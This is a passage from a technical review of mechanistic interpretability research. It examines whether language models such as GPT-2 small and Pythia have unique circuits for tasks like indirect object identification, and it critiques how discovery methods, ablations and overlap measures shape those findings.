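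Removing a second edge lowers accuracy by 68 percentage points, to 31%, which is harder to explain. If the edges mattered only as a chain, removing one would already break it and removing another would make no further difference, so they must affect the answer in some other way. The edge into the first MLP block could easily do so, since that block feeds every later layer. But accuracy also falls sharply when the two missing edges are the ones into and out of head 10.7. This is surprising because Wang and colleagues found that replacing the head's direct contribution increased the right name's lead.

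A score of 31% also means that the damaged model ranks the repeated name higher on about 69% of prompts. A model that could no longer distinguish the repeated name from the other would score about 50%. The damaged model therefore still responds to the repetition, but usually in the wrong direction, perhaps because repetition alone makes a name more likely. Chen and colleagues do not explain this pattern.

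Other tests suggest that the three edges are jointly important. Without them, the 20 circuits scored 52.3% on average, so their other 900 or so edges could not do the task alone. When Chen and colleagues barred DiscoGP from using the three edges, it found no IOI circuit that was more than 80% accurate.

The same edges may explain how two circuits with little overlap can both pass the completeness test. The IOI circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges share only 96, so removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second's edges in place, but accuracy still falls to 46%. If the circuits were separate, the second would keep working. One explanation is that both depend on some of the shared edges. Removing only the three core edges from the full model reduces accuracy to 31%, so a circuit that includes them may pass the completeness test regardless of what else it contains.

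Chen and colleagues also split the task by the order of the names. The right answer is always the second name in one half, as in "Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to", and always the first name in the other. For each half, DiscoGP found an accurate circuit that had fewer than 3.5% of all edges and used none of the three core edges. Chen and colleagues conclude that the core seems indispensable only when one treats IOI as a single task.

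However, each half is an easier task than IOI. A circuit that always chose the second name would score 100% on one half and 0% on the other, without detecting that a name was repeated. The model has position information that such a shortcut could use. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads influence the name movers more through the position of the repeated name than through the name itself. Running each circuit on the other half would show whether it solves IOI or only uses the order. Unless the circuits pass that test, they show that the core is dispensable for two simpler tasks but leave open whether it is dispensable for IOI.

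### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many different circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits on a given prompt, so that a circuit's output is a baseline plus the sum of its edges' contributions. There are so many possible sets of edges that some very different sets must have nearly equal sums.

For example, suppose there are 20 edges, each of which increases the right name's lead by between 0 and 1. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of them, but the total is always between 0 and 10, so it can take only 21 values when rounded to the nearest 0.5. Many of the choices must therefore round to the same value, and any two that do differ by at most 0.5. If one of them gives the right name a lead of 0.6, the other gives it a lead of at least 0.1, so both choose the same name and can't be told apart by that decision alone.

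Matching on more prompts is harder. Two prompts give 21^2 = 441 combinations of rounded values, three give 9,261, and four give 194,481. Only the last exceeds the number of choices, so in this example a match is guaranteed for three prompts but not for four.

In general, let *s* be the number of edges in a circuit, *B* the largest contribution of any edge, δ the permitted difference, and *D* the number of prompts times the number of logits compared on each. Two circuits must match if

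$$\binom{|E|}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

The left side is the number of circuits and the right side is the number of combinations of rounded values. If there are enough circuits per combination, at least two circuits with the same combination must also have a low overlap. The last step uses the decision margin, which is the difference between the logits of the top answer and the runner-up. If every logit changes by less than half this margin, the top answer stays the same.

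For GPT-2 small, the guarantee covers only a limited number of prompts. In the proof, each head and MLP block contributes one edge, for 156 in all, so there are at most about 6 × 10^45 circuits of any one size. If the logit difference could take 100 distinguishable values on each prompt, the inequality would hold for up to 22 prompts. With the full set of 32,491 edges and circuits of 1,158 edges, it would hold for just over 1,000 prompts. Matches may well exist for larger sets of prompts, because similar prompts tend to give similar sums, but this argument does not guarantee them.

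The proof also relies on strong assumptions. It ignores normalisation between layers and treats edge effects as additive near the full model's normal state. A circuit that zeroes more than 96% of the edges is far from that state, and the three-edge circuit shows how much a component's effect can change as a result.

The largest gap in Chen and colleagues' argument is that two circuits can match each other without matching the model. Having more circuits than combinations ensures only that two circuits have similar outputs, and both could be equally wrong, for example because both ignore the prompt. Chen and colleagues separately assume that the circuits' logits stay close to the full model's. Their argument explains why, if a model has many faithful circuits, those circuits are likely to have very different alternatives, but the evidence that GPT-2 has many faithful circuits comes from the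 experiments.

### A stricter test gives more similar circuits

The experiments use a weak test. IOI accuracy measures only which of two names has the higher probability, and a circuit can pass by counting names. Many different circuits may therefore pass, even if few of them resemble the model in other respects.

Chen and colleagues themselves provide the best evidence for this objection. They ran Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, with two losses and several random seeds for each. The losses were the method's original one, the KL divergence from the full model's distribution over the whole vocabulary, and a cross-entropy loss on only the task's answer.

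| Task and loss | Lowest IoU of any pair | Edges in every circuit | Average circuit size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, answer only | 0.064 | 35 | 320 | 98.7% |
| IOI, full distribution | 0.340 | 226 | 499 | 97.0% |
| Python documentation, answer only | 0.109 | 329 | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Python documentation, full distribution | 0.344 | 1,570 | 3,428 | 88.3% |

For IOI, requiring circuits to match the full distribution raised the lowest overlap from an IoU of 0.064 to 0.340. If the two circuits in a pair are the same size, they share about 12% of their edges at the first value and 51% at the second. Circuit size cannot explain the change, since the IoU expected by chance is below 1% in both cases. Much of the non-uniqueness therefore depends on how lenient the test is.

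On average, 45% of an IOI circuit's edges appear in every circuit that Edge Pruning found with the stricter loss, compared with 11% for the answer-only loss. A researcher could report only these shared edges, which do not depend on the random seed.

Matching the full distribution does not restore a unique circuit, because the least similar pair of circuits still differs in about half of its edges. These runs differed only in their seeds and had no penalty on overlap. In DiscoGP, adding such a penalty reduced the overlap of two IOI circuits from 18.5% to 4.1%. Chen and colleagues could not add the penalty directly to Edge Pruning because of how that method controls sparsity, so nobody knows how different two circuits could be while still matching the full distribution.

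The higher overlap also doesn't show that the shared edges determine which name the model prefers. Some may be included because the circuit must also reproduce the probabilities of thousands of other words. Chen and colleagues favour this explanation and call the resulting stability only apparent. Yu and colleagues object that KL divergence penalises a circuit for differences unrelated to the task. This objection is reasonable if the behaviour to explain is the preference for "Mary" over "John", but it means accepting that very different circuits can produce that preference. If the behaviour is the model's whole prediction on these prompts, the higher overlap is relevant, and the circuits are more alike.

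Methods that do not train masks can also find different circuits for the same task. Chen and colleagues found that ACDC's circuits vary with the order in which it tests the heads, and that EAP's circuits vary with the names in the prompts.

### Disjoint sets of neurons

Yavuz found another kind of alternative in three more recent language models. He selected 12 neurons for each two-step question and tested every subset to see which ones changed the answer, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". He then looked for pairs of subsets that shared no neurons but each changed the answer on its own. Among questions where patching all 12 neurons changed the answer, he found such pairs for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

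Unlike the IOI circuits, these subsets are disjoint, and Yavuz tested every subset, so it is certain which ones pass. However, a set that flips an answer is not a circuit. Yavuz also identified the subsets from logits, without checking what text the model would generate. For the Lion King question in Qwen, the four subsets whose generated text he did check all contained the same two neurons.

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, but for only 4 of the other 13 questions. For the remaining nine, any two successful subsets shared at least one neuron, although there may be alternatives that use neurons outside the selected 12.

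Simple arithmetic would produce such a pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead, their effects add up, and together they can reduce it by 6. If the lead is 2.5, two separate groups that each reduce it by 3 can each change the answer. If the lead is 4, two separate groups that could each change the answer would need a total effect of more than 8, which is more than the 6 available, so they cannot both exist. The same neurons can therefore seem interchangeable when the lead is small and indispensable when it is larger.

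Yavuz presents the link to confidence as exploratory because he chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen. The questions with larger leads also differ in content from the others, and many of them come from Qwen, where disjoint subsets were rarest. So the model or the questions could explain the difference, as well as confidence.

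## How much circuits change with data, settings and random seeds

Two runs of a discovery method often return different circuits, but this alone is weak evidence that a network has several good ones. The scores may be noisy because they come from a limited sample of prompts, or the search may depend on arbitrary choices, such as the order in which it tests the edges. Each possible cause has its own test:

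- For sampling noise, keep the method, settings and random seed fixed and rerun the search on separate samples of prompts. If noise is the cause, the overlap between circuits should approach 1 as the samples grow.
- For search choices, keep the prompts fixed and change only the order or the seed, then compare circuits of equal size on new prompts. If one is clearly more faithful, the other runs missed a better circuit.
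- For several good circuits, delete the idle edges from each circuit and test all the circuits on a large set of new prompts, with the same ablation and measure. If they all pass and still differ, neither more data nor a better search will remove the difference.

The causes can combine. If two circuits are almost equally good, a little noise can decide which one the search returns.

### Noise in the scores

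Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They patched each edge of GPT-2 small on IOI prompts and measured how much its effect varied from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation was often about half the mean for the patched effects, and often larger than the mean for EAP's estimates of the same effects.

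Such variation does not necessarily make a circuit unstable, because discovery methods average over many prompts. Suppose two edges have average effects of 1.00 and 0.95, and the circuit has room for only one. If each effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts and the two vary independently, averages over 100 prompts will rank the edges wrongly about 24% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, this rises to 36%. With 10,000 prompts, it is at most 0.02% for either standard deviation.

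To see how the noise affects finished circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the original prompts. They also ran it on newly generated and paraphrased prompts. The table shows the average overlap (IoU) between circuits and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differed from the model's.

| Task and model | Bootstrap samples | New prompts | Paraphrases |
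|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 (11%) | 0.88 (3%) | 0.89 (1%) |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 (66%) | 0.86 (15%) | 0.88 (16%) |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 (69%) | 0.76 (22%) | 0.74 (18%) |
| Choosing a later year, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 (21%) | 0.74 (24%) | 0.64 (22%) |
| Choosing a later year, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 (21%) | 0.51 (18%) | 0.85 (17%) |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the choice of edges depends heavily on the sample, while the general mechanism is more stable. But a bootstrap sample is meant to imitate a new sample of the same size, so the first two columns should be similar. The large difference in error for IOI in the Llama models suggests that the datasets also differed in some other way.

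Many of the circuits are also tiny, so a difference of a few edges can greatly reduce their overlap. In a related comparison, EAP-IG's IOI circuit for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had seven edges. Two circuits of that size that share five edges have an overlap of 0.56. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for subject–verb agreement overlapped perfectly, but EAP-IG's circuit for that task had only one edge. Circuits that disagree with the model on 69% of prompts don't reproduce its behaviour, so they can't be competing explanations of it.

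### More accurate scores

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates the effects of resampling prompts, rephrasing them and scoring them one at a time. It proposes CEAP, a variant of EAP-IG, to reduce the effect of resampling.

Where EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by an average gradient, CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step, then adds up the results:

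$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^k\big)$$

Here *M* is the measure, $x^k$ is the input after *k* of *K* steps, and $a^k$ is the activation at that point.

The difference matters when an activation changes unevenly. For example, if α runs from 0 to 1 along the path and the output is $a^2 + 0.8b$, with $a = \alpha^2$ and $b = \alpha$, the true effects are 1 for *a* and 0.8 for *b*. With many small steps, EAP-IG scores *a* at 2/3 and *b* at 0.8, so it ranks *b* first, while CEAP scores both correctly. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate contributions like these, CEAP always ranks edges correctly but EAP-IG can misrank them.

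The proof covers only the ranking for one pair of prompts, so the evidence for greater stability comes from experiments. For each of three tasks, Wu and colleagues drew four separate samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000. They compared the resulting circuits in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, one sentence template at a time. Circuits from different samples overlapped more under CEAP than under EAP-IG, or about as much, and the two methods' circuits were about equally faithful. CEAP can reduce the error in estimating an edge's effect, but not the real variation in that effect between prompts.

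### Different templates and single prompts

Rephrasing a prompt can change which circuit the model uses. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written in different templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them.

More prompts with the same mix of templates would reduce sampling noise, but the average might still combine parts of two circuits that the model uses on different sentences. This may be why Méloux and colleagues found high overlap between circuits from paraphrased datasets.

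Wu and colleagues argue that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the task can appear in unlimited templates. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls this impossible. But the two groups in GPT-2 small show that unlimited templates do not imply unlimited circuits.

Wu and colleagues also tested the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues to see whether sparsity forces a model to use one circuit for all templates. Overlap between the circuits for different templates rose with sparsity, but for one of the tasks, overlap with the circuits of other tasks rose by a comparable amount. The sparser models may simply reuse the same neurons for more purposes.

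Faithfulness scores also vary greatly between individual prompts. For one subject–verb prompt, the error |1 − *f*| was 0.27 for a 31-edge circuit but about 80 for a larger circuit. As before, *f* is the circuit's change in preference divided by the model's.

The error can reach such extreme values when its denominator, the model's own change in preference, is small. If the model's preference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.11, the error is 10, although the two differ by only 0.10. Changes of 0.80 and 0.60 differ by twice as much but give an error of 0.25. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found the largest errors where the model's own change was close to zero, and the unscaled difference tended to be smaller on those prompts. They consider this variation largely harmless, but a circuit can still be wrong on individual prompts even if the scaling exaggerates the error.

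### Choices in the search

ACDC has no random component, but it must test the attention heads in some order. Chen and colleagues ran it repeatedly on IOI with the same threshold, changing only the order of heads within each layer.

| Ablation | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one circuit | Average circuit size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 174 | 608 | 353 | 90.75% |
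| Zero | 302 | 6,951 | 2,195 | 87.50% |

With interchange ablation, about half of an average circuit's edges appear in every run. With zero ablation, only 14% do.

Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence against a unique circuit, but it has two possible explanations. In an OR gate, the order determines which of two equally good inputs ACDC keeps. In the earlier example with contributions of 0.2 and 0.1, the order determines whether ACDC keeps the better or worse edge. Average accuracy cannot distinguish these cases, but comparing the divergence of circuits of the same size on new prompts could.

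EAP always gives the same result on the same data, yet Chen and colleagues obtained different IOI circuits by changing only the names in the prompts. The circuits overlapped less as they kept more edges. They argue that a unique mechanism should produce the same circuit whatever the names. But noisy scores would produce different circuits even if the mechanism were unique. Noise would also explain the falling overlap if lower-ranked edges have closer scores and so swap ranks more easily. Repeating the experiment with increasingly large sets of names would test this.

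The evidence from random seeds is stronger. Chen and colleagues ran DiscoGP 20 times on IOI with different seeds and no penalty on overlap. Even the worst circuit chose the right name on 99.7% of prompts, but only 20 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. Every circuit passed, so a failed search cannot explain the differences. However, the test is lenient, and edges that have no effect may account for part of the variation.

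Circuits also vary with the discovery method and its settings. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC for comparable faithfulness, so some of the difference between the two methods' circuits is an optimality gap. Méloux and colleagues varied EAP-IG's settings on the task of choosing a later year. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the method returned circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size limits this overlap, which would be only 0.36 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

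### Choices in the measurement

Changing the ablation can change which circuit is correct, as in the compiled transformer described earlier. It can also change the score of a fixed circuit. In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same ablation procedure. They then retested the hand-made IOI circuit, whose original score was 87%, with several procedures:

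- Interchange ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than respecting the positions specified in the circuit.
- Using more reference prompts for mean ablation raised the score.
- Prompts in which the repeated name comes first gave higher scores than those in which it comes second.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a score of 100%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Dividing first also produced substantially higher scores on the IOI circuit.

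Later studies support the main finding. Senthil Kumar found circuits with interchange ablation and retested some of them with mean ablation. In the retests on the Python documentation task, a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92, but one of the same size in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00. Gao and colleagues tried a stricter test, in which the parts outside a circuit could take any values seen during pretraining. They found it much harder to pass than mean ablation, but still defend mean ablation as a reasonable substitute. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) assumes this sensitivity and measures how the effects of fixed sets of heads change with the replacement values.

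Circuits also change with the strength of the corruption, as Méloux and colleagues found in GPT-2 small when they corrupted prompts by adding different amounts of random noise to the embeddings. Different circuits may respond to small and large disturbances, so averaging them would not give a more accurate picture of either.

### Averaging and voting

Using more prompts reduces sampling noise directly. Another approach is to run the search on many subsamples and keep the edges that most runs agree on. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this into a guarantee. They create 1,000 subsamples by deleting each prompt with probability *p*, run a discovery method on each one, and keep an edge only if it receives more than a share *q* of the votes. The guarantee covers up to

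$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-q)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements in the original set of prompts.

The formula holds because replacing one prompt has no effect on subsamples that omit it. If *p* is 0.6, at most 40% of the votes can change. An edge with more than 95% of the votes therefore keeps a majority of more than 55%, though it might fall below the 95% threshold. Protecting against more changes requires deleting more prompts. With the same threshold, protecting against 59 changes would require deleting about 99% of the prompts from each subsample.

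In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG needed 30% of the edges to reach its best accuracy on IOI, while the voted circuit needed 12.9%. On the task of choosing a later year, EAP-IG needed 4% and the voted circuit needed 1%. All four circuits reached 100% accuracy. Anani and colleagues tuned the deletion probability and threshold for each task and reported the best combination.

They describe the circuits as provably reflecting the concept rather than artefacts of the dataset, but the guarantee covers only a limited number of changes to the data. If every prompt shares the same misleading feature, edges that respond to it can win every vote.

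*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) varies the pruning cut-offs instead of the data. For each prompt, it computes one graph of the influences between learned features, prunes it with several combinations of cut-offs, and keeps the edges that survive every time. Some combinations are strict for nodes and lenient for edges, and others are the reverse, because if each combination were simply stricter than the last, the result would always equal the strictest version. With nine combinations, the average overlap between two pruned graphs was about a third.

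This removes dependence on a single pair of cut-offs, but all nine graphs use the same scores, so any error in those scores affects them all.

With a greedy search such as ACDC, one can try several deletion orders and keep the smallest circuit that passes. In the earlier four-component network, a third of the orders lead to the larger circuit, so the chance that five random orders all miss the smaller one is about 0.4%. For real networks this chance is unknown, because nobody knows what share of orders lead to a good circuit.

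| Remedy | Sampling noise | Search choices | Several good circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| More prompts | Reduces it | No effect | Remain |
| Voting over subsamples | Reduces it | No effect | Remain, but may split the vote |
| Voting over cut-offs | No effect | Reduces dependence on the cut-offs | Remain, but may split the vote |
| Best of several orders | No effect | Reduces dependence on the order | Remain, but comparing the runs may reveal them |

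### Why a consensus circuit needs its own test

The edges that several runs share may not form a working circuit, even if every run returned a faithful one. In the four-component network, the faithful circuits $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c, d\}$ share only *a*, which does nothing by itself. Voting can fail in the same way. If half of the runs keep one input of an OR gate and half keep the other, neither input gets a majority, and the consensus omits both.

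Combining all the edges can also fail. In the XOR network, $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ both compute $x_2$. Together they compute $x_2 \oplus x_2$, which is always 0.

Nikankin and colleagues found a similar problem in language models when they removed edges whose scores were unstable across ten bootstrap samples. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the filtered circuits favoured the right answer more strongly, which improved the area under the faithfulness curve from 2.93 to 3.19. But their behaviour was further from the full model's, as measured by CMD, which rose from 0.041 to 0.097.

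Their filter is also less conservative than it appears. The spread of scores across bootstrap samples already estimates the uncertainty of the average score, but they divide that spread by the square root of the number of samples. With ten samples, this makes the interval about a third as wide as it should be, and more bootstrap samples would shrink it further without any new data.

Parekh tested the consensus nodes by copying their activations from one prompt into another with a different answer. On average over 20 prompts, this shifted the output towards the first prompt's answer 57% as far as copying every node that survived at least one cut-off. Copying the same number of random nodes shifted it 20% as far. The consensus nodes therefore influence the answer, but the experiment did not test whether they can produce it alone.

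The 11 edges shared by Chen and colleagues' IOI circuits passed that test, at least by the lenient standard of choosing between two names. Before running it, they deleted any shared edge that was not on a path from the input to the output.

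## Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Two circuits can share few edges and still carry out the same computation. In the six-component XOR network, $\{v_2, v_4\}$ and $\{v_3, v_5\}$ run the same algorithm in different components, while $\{v_1\}$ gives the same output by a different mechanism.

A comparison of edges cannot separate these cases, so researchers have turned to other tests:

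- Transfer: find a circuit on one kind of input and run it on another. If its edges serve only the first kind, accuracy should drop.
- Exchange of activations: copy an internal activation from a run under one condition into a run under another. If the rest of the model uses it normally, both conditions encode the information in the same way.
- Comparison of interpretations: work out which algorithm each circuit implements, or test whether two networks implement the same algorithm without naming it.

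Successful transfer does not show that two circuits work in the same way. Both $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ are right on all four inputs, so each transfers perfectly to any of them. A failure to transfer does show that two circuits do different things.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether language models use different circuits for common and rare words. Their main task is pure copying: the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model must produce the target. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the models' training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three sets of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

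Circuits from different bands differed only slightly more than circuits from repeated searches within the same band. In Pythia-1.4b, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. The gap was between 0.013 and 0.032 in all five models, too large to be due to chance.

On average, the circuits were almost as accurate on other bands as on their own. In Pythia-1.4b they averaged 88% on their own band and 86% on the others, and the difference was no more than three points in any model. But in Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. Rare words may need more of the same mechanism, but the smaller circuits evidently lack something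 that helps with them.

Edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4b, but edges that appeared in at least three recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. The components common to every condition in Pythia-1.4b included all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of copying, in which a head attends to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current text.

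The core can be almost as large as a typical circuit. In a second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, the core of edges shared by at least three conditions had between 28 and 367 edges, depending on the model, while whole circuits averaged between 30 and 386. Such a core is close to a typical circuit with the rarely selected edges removed.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the edges that seemed specific to one band by adding them to the edges common to all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the edges' own band and by 73.3 on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. The lowest share that transferred was 81%, in Pythia-70m.

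This result may overstate how generic the band-specific edges are. In all five models, the gain from adding these edges, measured on their own band, equals the entire gap between the common edges and the full circuit, to two decimal places. But in a separate analysis in the same paper, edges found in only one condition account for almost none of that gap. The added set may have included every edge outside the common core, even those shared by two to four conditions, which would make high transfer less surprising. The whole-circuit comparison avoids this problem.

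### Keeping edges or keeping components

The way one tests a circuit determines whether such differences are visible. Edge-level evaluation preserves only the circuit's own edges, while source-level evaluation, the looser test, preserves all outgoing edges of every component the circuit uses. If a head sends its output to 200 later inputs and the circuit includes one of these connections, source-level evaluation also preserves the other 199.

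An average circuit in Pythia-1.4b has about 2,260 edges, or five to six for each of the model's 408 heads and MLP blocks. If most of these components are the source of at least one edge, source-level evaluation leaves most of the model intact. In this model, the edges common to all five conditions scored 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70m the difference was 22 points.

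Source-level evaluation also treats two circuits as identical if they use the same components, even if those components are connected in entirely different ways. A study that relies on it may not detect that a circuit is incomplete or that two circuits are connected differently.

### Exchanging activations, and a positive control

In the exchange test, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the full model on a prompt from one band, copied the residual stream at the last token, and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time. The success rates for exchanges between bands and within a band differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

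These figures come from the layer where the exchange worked best, which was the last or second-to-last in two of the models (layer 11 of 12 and layer 23 of 24). The residual stream may already contain the answer that close to the output, in which case copying it would transfer the answer regardless of how the model computed it. The test shows that the bands share a format late in the model, but it provides less evidence about the earlier steps.

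Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a positive control to check that the transfer test can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six models, removing attention heads damaged only the copying rule and removing MLP blocks damaged only the table rule, so the two rules clearly used different parts of the model.

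| Comparison in the control task | Average overlap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated searches for the same rule | 0.789 | 99.9% of accuracy retained |
| Circuits for different rules | 0.211 | No benefit from rule-specific components |

The pipeline can therefore distinguish two mechanisms that do different jobs. The two rules require different answers, so a circuit for one should fail on the other. But the control does not show that the pipeline would distinguish two mechanisms that do the same job, such as $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$.

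The supposedly band-specific edges still helped their own band slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to interchange ablation, because it disappeared under zero ablation. In the three largest models, however, zero ablation reduced the benefit on every band to less than half a point, which left almost nothing to compare. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models was larger, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, but not statistically significant. Weak specialisation is therefore still possible.

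Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They studied one family of models, two tasks and one kind of input variation, mostly with one discovery method. ACDC made a single decision about each edge for all token positions, so the test could not detect whether two bands used the same edge at different positions. They also did not look for differences between features inside a component. Their evidence supports the claims that searches are unstable and that several subgraphs are equally good, but they do not claim to have shown that the models contain several independent pathways. Showing that would require removing several circuits from the same model.

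### Thousands of defensible analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis instead of the input to test whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would reach the same conclusion. Mahale studied IOI in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices: the discovery objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the faithfulness measure, the threshold for circuit size, the prompt format and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before running the main experiment.

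One discovery objective crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. More than half of these produced no circuit that met the threshold. The remaining 7,561 produced 3,218 distinct circuits, and the median overlap between two results was 4%.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Mahale's circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an overlap of 0.1%. By the reported counts, about 47% of pairs differ in size by a factor of 25 or more, so their overlap cannot exceed 4% even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one. The low median overlap is therefore weak evidence that analysts would find unrelated mechanisms.

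Mahale then used a fixed program to convert each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file with regulators. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their systems' general logic. Each statement described a circuit by the layers that dominate it and by how widely it spreads through the model. Mahale devised the conversion rule, and no company had filed such statements.

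Paired analyses gave different statements in 73.2% of cases. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1% of the results, and "late layers, sparse" accounted for 28.5%. Mahale proposed treating a statement as fit to file if a large enough share of defensible analyses agree on it. Even the most lenient version of this criterion required 80% agreement.

| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
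|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
| Same faithfulness measure | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, statement names only the layers | 27.1% |
| Random circuits, compared in the same way as the previous row | 38.2% |

The statements also depend on circuit size. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges produced the same one, and the counts imply that it was "early layers, distributed". The contrast between early and late layers is therefore partly due to size. Even with size fixed, analysts would disagree about the layers in more than a quarter of pairs. This is less disagreement than with random circuits, but still a poor result for an official document.

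### Whether the circuits fail on the same prompts

If discovery only picks different versions of one mechanism, disagreement about edges may not matter. Mahale addressed this objection by checking whether pairs of circuits were right and wrong on the same prompts. This test compares answers and does not exchange any activations. It uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

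Here $p_o$ is the share of prompts on which both circuits are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors are unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

The test does not support a conclusion this strong. A third of the results are circuits with only 10 edges, and accuracy at the low end was 51%, compared with 50% for guessing between two names. Circuits that cannot do the task are not alternative mechanisms for it, so disagreement between them is weak evidence of different mechanisms.

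Kappa is also hard to interpret for accurate circuits. Suppose two circuits are each right on 95 of 100 prompts and never fail on the same one. They agree on 90 prompts, but if their errors were independent they would agree on 90.5 on average, so kappa is slightly below zero. Yet they could be slightly damaged copies of the same mechanism. In Mahale's data, agreement rose to 92% as accuracy rose to 95%, but kappa never exceeded 0.047.

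Correcting for chance agreement also weakens some of the evidence on the other side. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in models above 70 million parameters. The circuits for Pythia-1.4b had average accuracies of 88% and 86%, so they would agree on 77% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. For Pythia-410m, with accuracies of 96% and 95%, the figure would be 91%. The circuits' errors may therefore be about equally uncorrelated in the two studies. The studies differ in whether they emphasise the circuits' equal performance or their failures on different prompts, but both can be true of the same pair.

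### Proof steps in dense and sparse models

A comparison can also make circuits look more similar than they are. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A typical task is to prove "*p* and *q*" from a proof of *p* and a proof of *q*. They compared circuits from a dense model with circuits from a separately trained model in which 75% of the weights were zero.

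When Sheng and Fu selected the ten most active attention heads in each circuit, the average overlap was 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. But many of the 1,024 heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by head number, so it tended to choose the same low-numbered heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head. The overlap for groups of connections was 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected by chance.

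Low overlap does not show that the mechanisms differ here either. Head numbers are arbitrary, so the same step can easily end up in different heads of two models. In a pair of examples that Sheng and Fu examined closely, attention in both models selected information from the prompt and wrote it into the residual stream, and later MLP blocks raised the scores of the correct proof commands. However, many different algorithms would fit such a general description.

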